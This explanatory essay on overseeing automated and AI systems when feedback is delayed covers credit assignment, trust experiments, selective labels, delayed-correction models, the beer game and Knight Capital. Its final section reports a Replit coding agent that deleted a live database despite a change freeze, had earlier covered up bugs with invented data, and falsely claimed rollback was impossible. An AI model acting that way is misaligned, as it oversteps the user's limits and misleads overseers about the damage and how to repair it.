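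The other objection is that oversight in advance may create an illusion of control. A written agenda, a review schedule and a record of revisions look like control even if nobody reads what the agent has done. The principal could sign off every Friday without opening the log, and an organisation could satisfy a regulator in the same way.

Baum and colleagues concede that nothing in their account prevents this pretence, but they think the account makes it easier to recognise. A token agenda is a flat list of rules without the reasons a real one gives, and a token inspection produces records without looking for patterns across many actions. The principal also remains answerable even if she has completed all the paperwork.

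Each of these signs is visible only to someone who looks for it. A failure in a fast system soon exposes a token review, but with a slow system the Friday signatures can accumulate for months and look exactly like those of a careful principal. They may mislead her too, since a long run without complaints feels like success, and people tend to infer control from success. Before the harm appears, the only way to tell the difference is to check the reviews themselves, for example by asking her which decisions she examined last Friday and what she changed as a result.

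## Tracing a late outcome back to the decision that caused it

Suppose a research head reviews her agent's work every Friday. Over six weeks, she rewrites the agent's agenda twice, approves a new booking rule and tells the agent to put journalists first. Then a student complains that he can't get a meeting. She has to decide what to change, but any of those four decisions could be to blame, or two of them together, or none. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which earlier decision produced a later outcome, whether good or bad.

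She would face the same problem if she had made all four decisions on one morning and heard the complaint that afternoon. Delay makes the problem worse because people keep making decisions while they wait, and each new decision is another possible cause. An overseer who gives a drone one command and sees it fall four seconds later has only that command to examine. But if an official approves one change a day to the eligibility software and first hears of wrongful refusals after 90 days, there are about 90 changes to check.

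### Sharing the credit among earlier decisions

Engineers face the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A program that plays a long game may be rewarded or penalized only at the end, when it wins or loses. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, wrote his 1984 doctoral dissertation on the problem.

A standard technique is the eligibility trace, a number that determines how much credit or blame a decision receives when an outcome arrives. The number starts at 1 when the program makes the decision and shrinks by a fixed proportion at every later step. If a program makes seven decisions, loses immediately after the seventh, and multiplies each trace by 0.9 per step, the seventh decision has a trace of 1 and the first has a trace of about 0.53.

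| Decision | Trace when the loss arrives | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 10.2% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 14.0% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 15.5% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 17.3% |
| 7 | 1.00 | 19.2% |

With a decay factor of d per step, decision k out of n has a trace of dⁿ⁻ᵏ, and its share of the blame is that number divided by the sum of all the traces. The share depends only on when the program made the decision. If the first of seven decisions caused the loss and the other six were harmless, then with d = 0.9 the harmless ones still receive about 90 per cent of the blame, and the last one receives nearly twice as much as the first.

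Software can tolerate this because it can play thousands of games. If the last decision has nothing to do with the result, it gets credit after wins and blame after losses, and the two roughly cancel out. A bad first decision accumulates blame, even if only a little per game. An overseer who sees four outcomes a year has too few for the errors to cancel.

Long delays also make it hard to choose a decay. With a decay of 0.9, a decision followed by 90 others has a trace of about 0.00008, so the program would hardly revise it even if it caused the whole outcome. A decay of 0.99 keeps the trace at 0.40 but spreads the blame fairly evenly over all 91 decisions, from 0.7 per cent for the first to 1.7 per cent for the last. Officials have much the same trouble when they look only at last week's changes or distrust every change since the summer.

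### A naval game with two AI advisers

The game that Parakh and Feigh used to study delayed outcomes also had up to seven decisions. Each player commanded an aircraft carrier and five aircraft against an enemy group. Once a minute, players had 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. Two AI advisers, DefenseAI and OffenseAI, recommended the numbers for defence and attack respectively. An aircraft lasted two minutes at most and could not fly again, so players who launched all five early had none left for later decisions. When the game ended, after seven minutes or the loss of a carrier, players saw a final score based on the damage to each carrier, with negative scores displayed as zero.

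Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them. Each played two practice games and then six that counted. The advice was imperfect throughout. DefenseAI's strategy was to launch several defenders as soon as the enemy arrived, but launching them late and gradually was associated with higher scores. The timing of attacks made less difference. A player who had followed DefenseAI and lost therefore probably had more to gain from changing the defence than the attack.

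Players who kept the same defensive strategy from one game to the next often switched from attacking early to attacking late after seeing a score of zero, but did so much less often after a positive score. Players who had divided their aircraft between defence and attack also tended to stay close to a defensive strategy that had just failed. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misjudged which decisions to correct because the result came only after a whole sequence of decisions. They suggest that players took a loss as a sign of too little defence and held back their attacking aircraft as a reserve.

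This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. Parakh and Feigh analysed changes to the defence and changes to the attack separately and never compared them directly. Some players did change their defence after a loss, including those who had been launching defenders immediately and in batches, a change associated with better scores. The sample is also small. Judging by the standard errors, the main analysis of attack timing included only about 27 transitions between games.

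The design also leaves other explanations open. No two consecutive games had the same difficulty, so a player who attacked later may have been responding to the new game rather than drawing a lesson from the old one. Because both tasks drew on the same five aircraft, delaying an attack was also partly a way to strengthen the defence. Parakh and Feigh asked players after every game how far they trusted each adviser and whether it had given bad advice, but did not analyse the answers, so any claim about what players blamed is an inference from what they changed.

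The experiment's largest limitation is that it didn't isolate the effect of delay. A leaderboard showed both sides' scores during play, so players had some feedback before the end, and no group received immediate feedback on each decision. Players might have made the same corrections with immediate feedback. The experiment shows how people respond to a poor result after a series of decisions with two advisers, but we can only guess how much delay affects that response.

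### Experiments that vary the delay

Experiments on causal learning do compare delays, although with simpler tasks and delays of only a few seconds. In 1989 Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson asked people to judge whether pressing a button made a triangle light up on a screen. With delays of four seconds or more, people could not tell a button that worked from one that had no effect.

Greville and Buehner (2012), in *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, ran a similar test with 91 students. Each press of the button had a 50 or 75 per cent chance of lighting the triangle after 0, 2 or 5 seconds, and the triangle also lit up by itself once every ten seconds. After two minutes, the students rated how effective the button was. Ratings fell as the delay grew. The students also distinguished less clearly between the 50 and 75 per cent buttons when the effect came late,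 which suggests that delay makes it harder to judge how strong a cause is, as well as whether it is a cause at all.

Greville and Buehner's next experiment, with 71 people, is closer to an overseer's problem. Participants watched three pointing hands, each of which pressed its own button once every four seconds. Only one button lit the triangle, and participants had to say which. They chose more slowly and less accurately as the delay rose from 0 to 5 seconds. At five seconds, the triangle always lit during the next round of presses, when the other hands might have just pressed their buttons, so anyone who blamed the most recent press would often have picked the wrong hand.

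People whose ratings held up better under delay also tended to identify the right button more often, with a correlation of 0.36. Neither skill was related to how strongly a person preferred money now to more money later. An impatient overseer is therefore not necessarily worse at tracing late effects, at least when the delay is only a few seconds.

Overseers often receive results in batches. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*. They had 87 students sort rectangles of green dots into two categories over 600 trials. Some students heard a tone after every answer that indicated whether it was right. Others gave six answers, then heard one high tone for each correct answer followed by one low tone for each mistake, so they knew how many they had got wrong but not which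 ones.

When the size of the rectangle alone determined the category, the delay barely mattered by the end. People were correct 84 per cent of the time with delayed feedback and 85 per cent with immediate feedback. When the category depended on both size and dot density, in a way that is hard to put into words, accuracy was 71 per cent with delayed feedback and 82 per cent with immediate feedback. The true gap in this harder task was probably larger, because the figures exclude eleven people who failed to learn, eight of whom had the harder task with delayed feedback.

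An official could probably use a quarterly summary to discover that the eligibility software refuses everybody who leaves one box blank, but the summary may be nearly useless if the software refuses people with a particular combination of age, income and disability code. But the experiment changed both when people received the result and how much information it contained, so the delay did not necessarily cause the damage. Later experiments by Edmunds and colleagues showed that the size of the effect depends on the images and the type of rule.

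Brain studies suggest that learning from delayed feedback differs partly from learning from immediate feedback. Foerde and Shohamy (2011), in *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans*, found that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs a brain region called the striatum, had trouble learning from immediate feedback but not from feedback delayed by a few seconds. In healthy people, learning from immediate feedback activated the striatum, and learning from delayed feedback activated the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events. *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback* (2025) cites the opposite result in people with amnesia, who had trouble learning only when feedback was delayed.

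These findings make sense if learning from a late outcome requires remembering the decision. People can easily remember what they did seconds ago. After 90 days, an official may not remember the decision and would then have to rely on records and on tools that link outcomes to decisions.

Waiting for an outcome may not make people more thoughtful. Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, with 56 people who had to learn when to press a key and when to hold back. People find it easier to act to win something and to hold back to avoid a loss, even when the opposite is correct. This bias was robust whether feedback came after 0.5 or 6.5 seconds.

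That gives another reason to doubt that delay explains how people played the naval game. Players who attacked later after a defeat were also holding back to avoid a loss. If the same bias influenced them, they might have held back however quickly they learned the result.

### What makes a late cause easier to find

Delay interferes less with judging causes when people expect it, as the experiment with the hidden marble showed. Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, reconsidered the results of Shanks and his colleagues in light of people's prior knowledge. People in those experiments probably assumed that a working button would turn on the light immediately, so a late light looked like a coincidence.

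Knowing the mechanism also narrows the possible causes. If a refusal letter cites the applicant's disability status, the official can rule out every recent change that affected only how income is calculated. She could do this after a day or a year, because the reasoning does not depend on how much time passed between the change and the refusal.

Regular delays also help people link an outcome to its cause. In experiments with button presses, people judged a cause to be stronger when its effect followed after a fixed interval than after a varying one, even with longer practice. In *Temporal predictability enhances judgements of causality in elemental causal induction*, Greville and Buehner found the same effect in people who only watched the events, as overseers usually do.

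Faults in the benefits office would be easier to trace if they surfaced after a consistent delay. If officials approved one change a day and faults always surfaced exactly 90 days after a change, only one change could have caused a fault that surfaced today. If the delay instead varied from 50 to 130 days, with the same average, about 80 changes could have caused it. An office that could not speed up its appeals might still learn more from them by making their timing consistent. However, this extends a result about delays of seconds to a process in which many people can cause variation.

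Participants in Greville and Buehner's button task pressed less often when the effect was delayed, apparently waiting to see what one press did before trying another. An official who approved fewer changes at a time would have fewer possible causes to consider when a late outcome appeared, but could leave a known fault in place for months.

### Relying on an AI before the results arrive

Until the outcome is known, an overseer has to decide how much to rely on an AI system without knowing how well it is doing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied people in this position. Students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was in fact OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. With some students it argued for the right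 answer in all of the first four conversations, and with others in none of them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

The table gives the percentage of students who ended up agreeing with the adviser in the fifth conversation.

| Student's confidence before the fifth conversation | Correct answers shown? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
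|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low | No | 90% | 89% |
| High, and the student was right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High, and the student was right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students relied much more on an adviser with a good record when they saw the correct answers, but the record made no reliable difference when they didn't. The low-confidence rows in the table come from two experiments run at different times, while the high-confidence rows come from a single experiment that randomly assigned 420 students to the conditions. Half of those 420 students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and the table covers only conversations.

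Jones and colleagues compared feedback with no feedback and did not compare early feedback with late. Their results are still relevant to delay, because an overseer who has not yet received feedback is in the same position as a student who never saw the answers. If feedback takes 90 days to arrive, the overseer has none for the first three months. The low-confidence students also began with considerable trust and lost it only when they saw mistakes, so an overseer's untested impression may well be too favourable.

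Even without feedback, the students evidently noticed some of the adviser's bad arguments on questions where they felt confident. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 88 per cent of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 54 per cent when it was wrong. An official who knows the eligibility rules well can likewise recognise a wrong refusal by reading the file, long before an appeal arrives.

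People's opinion of a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. Students who never saw the answers rated the always-wrong adviser as making more mistakes than the always-right one, but followed both equally often when unsure. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) also found in *Not All Trust is the Same* that reported trust and actual reliance are distinct, and they recommend measuring them separately. An overseer who says she has become more sceptical of a system may still approve its recommendations as often as before.

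First impressions of an AI may last even when people get some feedback. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 53 people searched images for soldiers, with an AI recommendation on every image. They did this in five sessions, with two days between sessions, and got feedback the day after each one. Some people saw scores for themselves and the AI, some saw explained examples, and the rest saw only how they ranked. A statistical model built to predict trust from the second session onwards explained about 70 per cent of the variation. This fell to 52 per cent when people's initial trust was removed from the model, a larger drop than for any other single factor.

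This could mean that later evidence hardly changes people's early impressions, but it may partly reflect how people use rating scales. Someone who tends to choose sixes will give a six at the start and again two weeks later. Every group waited a day for feedback, so the study cannot show whether faster feedback would have weakened the influence of initial trust.

### Refusals that hide their own errors

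An overseer can never see some outcomes, however long they wait, because the system's own decision hides them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the correct answer for a case. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long known a version of it. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients who already look ill, nobody finds out how many of the others had the disease.

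*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the common example of bail. A court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them. If the judge detains someone who would have done no harm, no outcome reveals the mistake.

Suppose the eligibility software in a benefits office approves 8,000 applications, 160 of them wrongly, and refuses 2,000, 300 of them wrongly. Later income checks expose all 160 wrong approvals, but only 30 of the 300 people wrongly refused appeal and win. The others give up, move away or never learn that they qualified.

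| | Actual errors | Errors the office sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong refusals | 300 | 30 |

The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is plausible because many applicants, unlike Marie Noon, have no attorney to contest a refusal. The software wrongly refuses nearly twice as many people as it wrongly approves, but the officials see five times as many wrong approvals as wrong refusals. They would reasonably conclude that it is too generous. If they make it stricter, it will probably refuse more eligible people, and most of those errors will stay hidden too.

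Software that learns from its own past decisions can go wrong in the same way without any official's involvement. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a toy example in which a model receives results only for the cases it accepts, and all of those turn out well. The model that best fits these results is the most extreme one allowed, whatever the truth about the rejected cases. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes an equivalent problem for an AI system that screens its own possible actions. If the system gives a good action a low score, it never takes that action, so it never gets the result that would correct the score.

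One solution is to give every kind of case some chance of revealing its outcome. How hard this is depends on the type of outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that occur only if the system accepts the case. A refused applicant's eligibility is a hidden fact that an official can often establish by checking the file. Without waiting for any appeals, the office could check 200 of the 2,000 refusals at random. It would expect to find about 30 wrong ones, or 15 per cent, and could estimate that the total number of wrong refusals was between 200 and 400.

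Tracing an outcome to a decision is harder when an overseer stops a drone. If she grounds it because its path looks dangerous, no crash occurs, and no file can show her whether one would have. She could let some suspicious flights continue to see what happens, but few people would accept that over a crowded garden. A simulation could give her an estimate. Without one, she may go on stopping safe flights for years and take the absence of crashes as proof that she was right.

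## Correcting a system when feedback is slow

Suppose an official has found the change that causes wrongful refusals and knows how to fix it. Delayed reports can still lead her to overcorrect, because they describe the software as it was weeks ago, before her latest adjustments took effect. People can make the same mistake with an unfamiliar shower. The water is cold, so they turn the tap, feel no difference for several seconds, turn it further, and get scalded.

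### The simplest model of a delayed correction

One equation is enough to show when this happens. Suppose the eligibility software refuses 100 more people a week than it should, and the official can make it stricter or more lenient by degrees. Call this excess the error, e, which becomes negative if the software refuses too few people. She keeps adjusting the software in proportion to the error in her latest report:

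de(t)/dt = −K × e(t − τ)

The left side is how fast the error is changing now. On the right, K is how strongly she reacts, and τ is the age of the information behind the current adjustment. In the office, τ is the feedback delay plus the correction delay, because news of a wrong refusal has to reach her and her change then has to reach the software. If K is 0.5 a week, she removes 50 refusals a week for as long as her reports show an error of 100.

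Whether the error settles depends only on K multiplied by τ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) lists the possible outcomes for K = 1, and changing the units of time extends them to any other K.

| K × τ | What happens to the error |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/e, about 0.37 | It shrinks to zero without overshooting |
| Between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57 | It overshoots, but the swings get smaller and it settles |
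| Above 1.57 | It swings back and forth more and more widely |

*A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) proves the upper limit by finding the point at which the swings neither shrink nor grow. Suppose the error follows a steady wave, e = sin(ωt). Its rate of change is ω cos(ωt), which the equation requires to equal −K sin(ωt − ωτ). If ωτ is π/2, a quarter of a cycle, the right side becomes K cos(ωt). The two sides match when ω = K, so Kτ is π/2. The official's information is then a quarter of a cycle old, so her reports show the error at its peak when it has just reached zero, and she makes her largest correction when none is needed.

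When K is 0.5 per week, K times the delay is 0.5 for a one-week delay and 2 for a four-week delay. The table shows both cases, starting from the same error.

| Week | Error with a one-week delay | Error with a four-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −100 |
| 6 | −1 | −150 |
| 8 | 0 | −100 |
| 12 | 0 | 167 |
| 16 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 0 | −260 |

With the four-week delay, the official has solved the problem by week 2 but doesn't know it. Her reports keep showing 100 until week 4, so she keeps making the software more lenient, and by then it refuses 100 people too few. The reports take another two weeks to show that she has gone too far. Each swing is nearly 40 per cent larger than the one before, although she reads every report correctly and always adjusts in the right direction for the error it shows.

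She could avoid this by reacting less strongly, but then she has to be very patient. If she learns of errors after 90 days and each change takes 14 days to install, τ is 104 days. The error then settles without overshooting only if she corrects at most 2.5 per cent of it per week. If she corrects more than about 10.6 per cent per week, the swings grow. At the 2.5 per cent limit, the error shrinks in the long run by 63 per cent every 104 days, which is the fastest rate any value of K can achieve.

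The model assumes that the official has identified the right cause and that every adjustment does exactly what she expects. It also assumes that the error never changes by itself and can grow without limit, whereas real software cannot refuse more people than apply. The model applies only to gradual corrections. If one faulty rule causes all the refusals and she can switch it off, she needs only one correction and the error will not oscillate.

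The equation also ignores the fact that real delays vary. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) concludes that a loop is more stable when its delay is spread out than when it is fixed. An irregular delay makes it harder to trace a refusal to its cause, but it also blurs the old information, which makes a violent overcorrection less likely. An office that handled appeals on a more regular schedule could trace refusals more easily but would be slightly more prone to overcorrect.

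The official in the model also reacts to each report as if she had done nothing since the events it describes. People in experiments come close to doing this, although it seems a strange thing to assume about a competent person.

### The beer game

The best-known evidence comes from a beer supply game that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed to teach management students. Sterman (1987) analysed it as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. Four players form a chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player receives orders from the next player down the chain, ships beer from stock, and orders more from the next player up. Orders and deliveries take time, so players wait at least three or four weeks for the beer they order. Each week, a player pays 50 cents for every case in stock and a dollar for every case owed to a customer. Players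 may not discuss strategy.

The only outside change is in customer demand, which rises from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stays there. The game stops after about 36 simulated weeks.

Sterman collected 48 games and analysed the 11 with reliable records, which gave him 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. Orders and stocks swung up and down in every game, with an average cycle of 21 weeks. On average, a player's backlog peaked at 35 cases, and a few weeks later the same player had 40 cases in stock. The swings also grew along the chain from customer to factory. Customer demand rose by four cases a week, but orders at the factory rose by 28, to an average peak of 32 cases a week.

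On average, teams spent ten times as much as they would have by following a simple ordering rule. The comparison is fair because the rule used only information that the players had. Sterman's selection of games probably made the players look better than they were, since the games he discarded for poor record-keeping tended to have the widest swings.

To find out what went wrong, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders. In this rule, a player orders enough to replace expected sales, adds a fraction of any shortfall in stock, and subtracts some of the beer already on its way. On average, the rule explained 71 per cent of the variation in orders. Ideally, players would have counted all of the beer on its way, but on average they counted 34 per cent of it, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds.

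Sterman compares ignoring earlier orders to a hungry diner ordering another meal every time the waiter passes because the first has not yet arrived. One player acting as factory manager did almost exactly that, ordering 65 per cent of the shortfall each week and ignoring all previous orders, although delivery took three weeks. In the delayed-correction equation, 0.65 times 3 is 1.95, well above the limit of 1.57. The player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the unwanted stock later reached 69 cases. Another team's factory manager faced even larger orders but counted all the cases already on their way and cut back before the backlog peaked.

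The players blamed customers for swings they had collectively caused. Many told Sterman afterwards that they had felt helpless against forces outside their control. When asked to draw customer demand, most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Some did not believe the real figures when they saw them.

This is the opposite of the moving-dot experiment, in which hidden help made students feel more in control than their steering justified. The beer players' decisions had large effects, but these came back late and mixed with the effects of everyone else's decisions, and the players experienced them as something that happened to them. They were partly right to feel helpless, since no player could control the other three. But that feeling led many of them to the wrong remedy, better forecasts of demand. Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast would not help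 a manager who ignores the orders already placed. An official in the same position might commission a study of why applicants' circumstances keep changing, even though her own adjustments are causing the swings.

### Other experiments on delayed control

Missing information does not fully explain the result. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of customer demand was and removed the usual business reasons for varying an order. Orders still swung more widely further up the supply chain. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, a review of such experiments, also found that players gave too little weight to orders they had placed but not yet received. It suggested sharing stock and sales data and shortening the delays.

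The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay with a simulated forest fire, which is closer to live oversight. The player is a fire chief at a command post. A spotter plane reports fires, the chief sends orders to firefighting units, and the units report their position and activity while the fire spreads. Brehmer distinguished the time before an order takes effect, the time the firefighting takes, and the time a report takes to come back. These correspond roughly to execution, outcome and reporting delay. The chief experiences all three as a wait in which nothing seems to improve, and needs other information to tell them apart.

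Late reports and slow-moving fire units call for different responses. If reports are late, the fire may already be out and sending more units is a waste, whereas if the units are still on the road, the fire is as bad as it looks. In an experiment that Brehmer and Allard published in 1991, late reports made players considerably worse at containing the fire. Players could have avoided the wait for reports by letting units act on their own judgement, but they made little use of this option.

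Many real-world corrections have side effects that disturb the system again. If an office makes its eligibility rules more lenient, for example, more people may apply, and the extra applications may cause more errors. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) simulated this in a computer experiment. People adjusted a stock towards a target, and each adjustment also changed the disturbance pushing the stock away from it. Diehl varied the strength and delay of this side effect.

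In a later paper from this line of work, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) reported that people did worse both when delays were longer and when the side effects were stronger. An overseer may therefore struggle even if she sees the results of her corrections promptly, when those corrections provoke strong reactions from applicants or other software.

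Fu and Gonzalez found that people's results in the beer game improved significantly when they played it repeatedly, contrary to the view that people lack the mental ability for such tasks. But the game compresses 36 weeks into about an hour and a half. An official who had to wait for real results would need most of a year to play it once. By the third round, the software and the rules would have changed, and someone else would probably hold the official's job.

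When people lack experience with a system, explaining how it works may help them more than showing them results. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, people managed simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback, meaning information about how the parts of the task affected one another, did best, followed by those who received guidance in advance. Earlier studies had found that seeing only the outcomes did not improve performance in similar tasks.

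### Counting corrections already under way

The delayed-correction equation shows how much the forgotten corrections matter. Let C be the total of the corrections that have taken effect since the events in the official's latest report. If the report shows an error of 100 and she has since removed 60, the current error is 40. She can work this out without waiting for another report. Suppose she subtracts a fraction β of C before she reacts:

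de(t)/dt = −K × [e(t − τ) − β × C(t)]

If β is 0, this is the original equation. If β is 1, the expression in brackets equals the current error and the delay drops out. With K at 0.5 per week and a four-week delay, the error then falls from 100 to 37 after two weeks and 14 after four, and never overshoots. The official gets the same late reports as before, and her first adjustment is just as large.

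She does not have to count every earlier correction. With β at 0.34, the average in the beer game, the longest delay she can tolerate rises from 3.1 weeks to about 7.5. If she counts at least half of her earlier corrections, the error settles however long the delay is. The beer game itself is harder to stabilize, because the players pass their overreactions along the chain. These results depend on each correction having the effect she expects. If a change that should remove 60 refusals removes only 30, she will believe she is closer to the target than she is until the delayed reports arrive.

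A predictive display calculates where the system is heading, given the commands already sent, and shows this to the overseer alongside the system's last known state. Isono and Yanagisawa (2023), in *Predictive Wand*, tested one on 24 students, who used a joystick to keep a square inside a winding course that scrolled down a screen. The square responded after an average execution delay of 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds. On some runs, an arrow extended from the square to the point it would reach by the end of the delay if the student held the joystick still.

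Without the arrow, students kept the square on the course for less time when delays were longer, and they rated it as less under their control. The arrow helped them stay on course at a delay of 800 milliseconds and made them feel more in control at 400 and 800. Moment-to-moment variation in the delay made no measurable difference. The students made every movement themselves, so the arrow raised felt control by giving them better information, whereas the hidden help in the moving-dot experiment raised it by overruling participants.

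The arrow is accurate only if the joystick stays where it is. Isono and Yanagisawa did not test sharper bends on people, but their simulations suggest that on such a course the arrow would reduce people's sense of control at delays of 800 milliseconds or more, because it would keep pointing to places the square would never reach.

A benefits office could use the same idea on a much slower scale. Next to the latest refusal figures, a screen could list every change made since the period they cover, its expected effect, and the date when that effect should start to appear in the figures. The official would see that the 100 excess refusals in the report have probably fallen to 40. None of these studies tested such a display over months, and forecasting the effect of a rule change is much harder than extending a line on a screen. But the list would be useful even without forecasts, because the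 most common mistake in the beer game was to ignore changes already made whose effects had not yet appeared.

### How much harm builds up

A faulty system goes on causing harm while people wait to find out and while they repair it. If it makes errors at a constant rate, the total is simple to calculate:

number of errors = error rate × (feedback delay + correction delay)

If the software wrongly refuses 4 people a day, the official learns of the errors after 90 days, and the repair takes another 14, the total is 4 × 104, or 416 wrong refusals. The software makes 360 of them before the first appeal reaches the official and 56 during the repair.

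Cutting a day from either delay prevents four refusals, but the delay in learning of the fault is much longer, so there are far more days to cut. Organisations tend to judge themselves on how fast they repair a fault after they hear about it. In this example, halving the repair time would spare 28 people, compared with 180 if the office halved the time it took to learn of the fault.

The number of errors also understates the harm done by a delay, because the people refused first wait the longest. If everyone who was refused gets their cover back on the day of the repair, they will have gone without it for 52 days on average, or about 21,600 days in total.

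| Days to learn | Days to fix | Wrong refusals | Total days without cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14 | 416 | 21,600 |
| 90 | 7 | 388 | 18,800 |
| 90 | 0 | 360 | 16,200 |
| 45 | 14 | 236 | 7,000 |

The total number of days grows with the square of the delay, so halving the full 104-day delay would cut the total by three-quarters. The third row approximates what happens if the official can suspend refusals on the day she learns of the fault and repair it later.

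The formula overestimates the harm when harm follows a decision after a delay. If the refusals took effect 30 days after the software made them, then on day 104 the last 120 would not yet have hurt anybody, and the office could withdraw them. The formula underestimates the harm if the fault gets worse, or if the first repair overcorrects and creates a new error that takes another 104 days to find and fix.

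### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Even with instant feedback, the harm equals the error rate multiplied by the time taken to correct the system, so a fast machine can do great harm before it is corrected. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. Its software was an automatic order router that followed fixed rules, not an AI model.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened that morning. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

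| Time on 1 August (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 08:01 | An internal system starts sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", the name of the old function |
| By 09:30 | The system has sent 97 of these emails, and nobody has acted on them |
| 09:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

In those 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended share purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales.

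The reporting delay was close to zero. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring tool lagged under the load and gave inaccurate figures. Staff had no written procedure for this kind of emergency and tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they misidentified the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. In a system this fast, a wrong correction loses a lot of money within seconds.

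The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for any human overseer to enforce the limit. Even a person who spotted the problem at once and shut down the router after two minutes would have let through about 180,000 trades.

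Knight had time to prevent the loss, but nearly all of that time came before the market opened. The chance to correct the fault began by 08:01 at the latest, 89 minutes before the first faulty trade. It arguably began days earlier, when a second technician could have checked the eighth server. The SEC described the emails as an opportunity to find the fault. That seems fairer than calling them a warning that people ignored, since they were not designed as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

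Very little could be undone afterwards. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, explained in a statement summarised in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that rules already in place determined which trades the exchanges could cancel. Knight had to sell the rest of what it had bought. The next day it announced a loss of $440 million, which Popper (2012) put at $10 million a minute. The SEC later gave a slightly higher figure for the loss.

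### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, an AI agent did damage even faster, but its user recovered the data. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval.

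The agent wrote that the deletion took "seconds". This is plausible for a single database command, though a language model's account of its actions is weak evidence. Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss some time later. Landymore, in *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible*, quotes a post in which Lemkin threatened trouble if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. The exact reporting delay is unclear, but it hardly matters for prevention. Even if Lemkin had been watching, he would have had to read, understand and stop the command before it finished.

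Lemkin had some warning that the agent was unreliable. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, he had already found that it covered up bugs with invented data and false reports. An overseer who sees that can reasonably take away an agent's access to live data, and this was probably Lemkin's last chance to prevent the deletion.

The correction window lasts until nobody can undo the harm, so it was still open after the data disappeared. Replit could roll a project back to an earlier state, including database changes, according to its documentation as quoted in The Stack. But when Lemkin asked, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that no backup existed. Both statements were false. He tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the data. He estimated that he still lost about 100 hours of work, and he described the app as a demonstration, although its records were real.

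While Lemkin believed the agent, he could still control the outcome but didn't realize it. If he had accepted its answer and started to rebuild the database by hand, he might have made a recoverable loss permanent. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he has since learned. An overseer who relies on the faulty system to find out whether its damage is reversible has no independent way to know how much time is left to reverse it.

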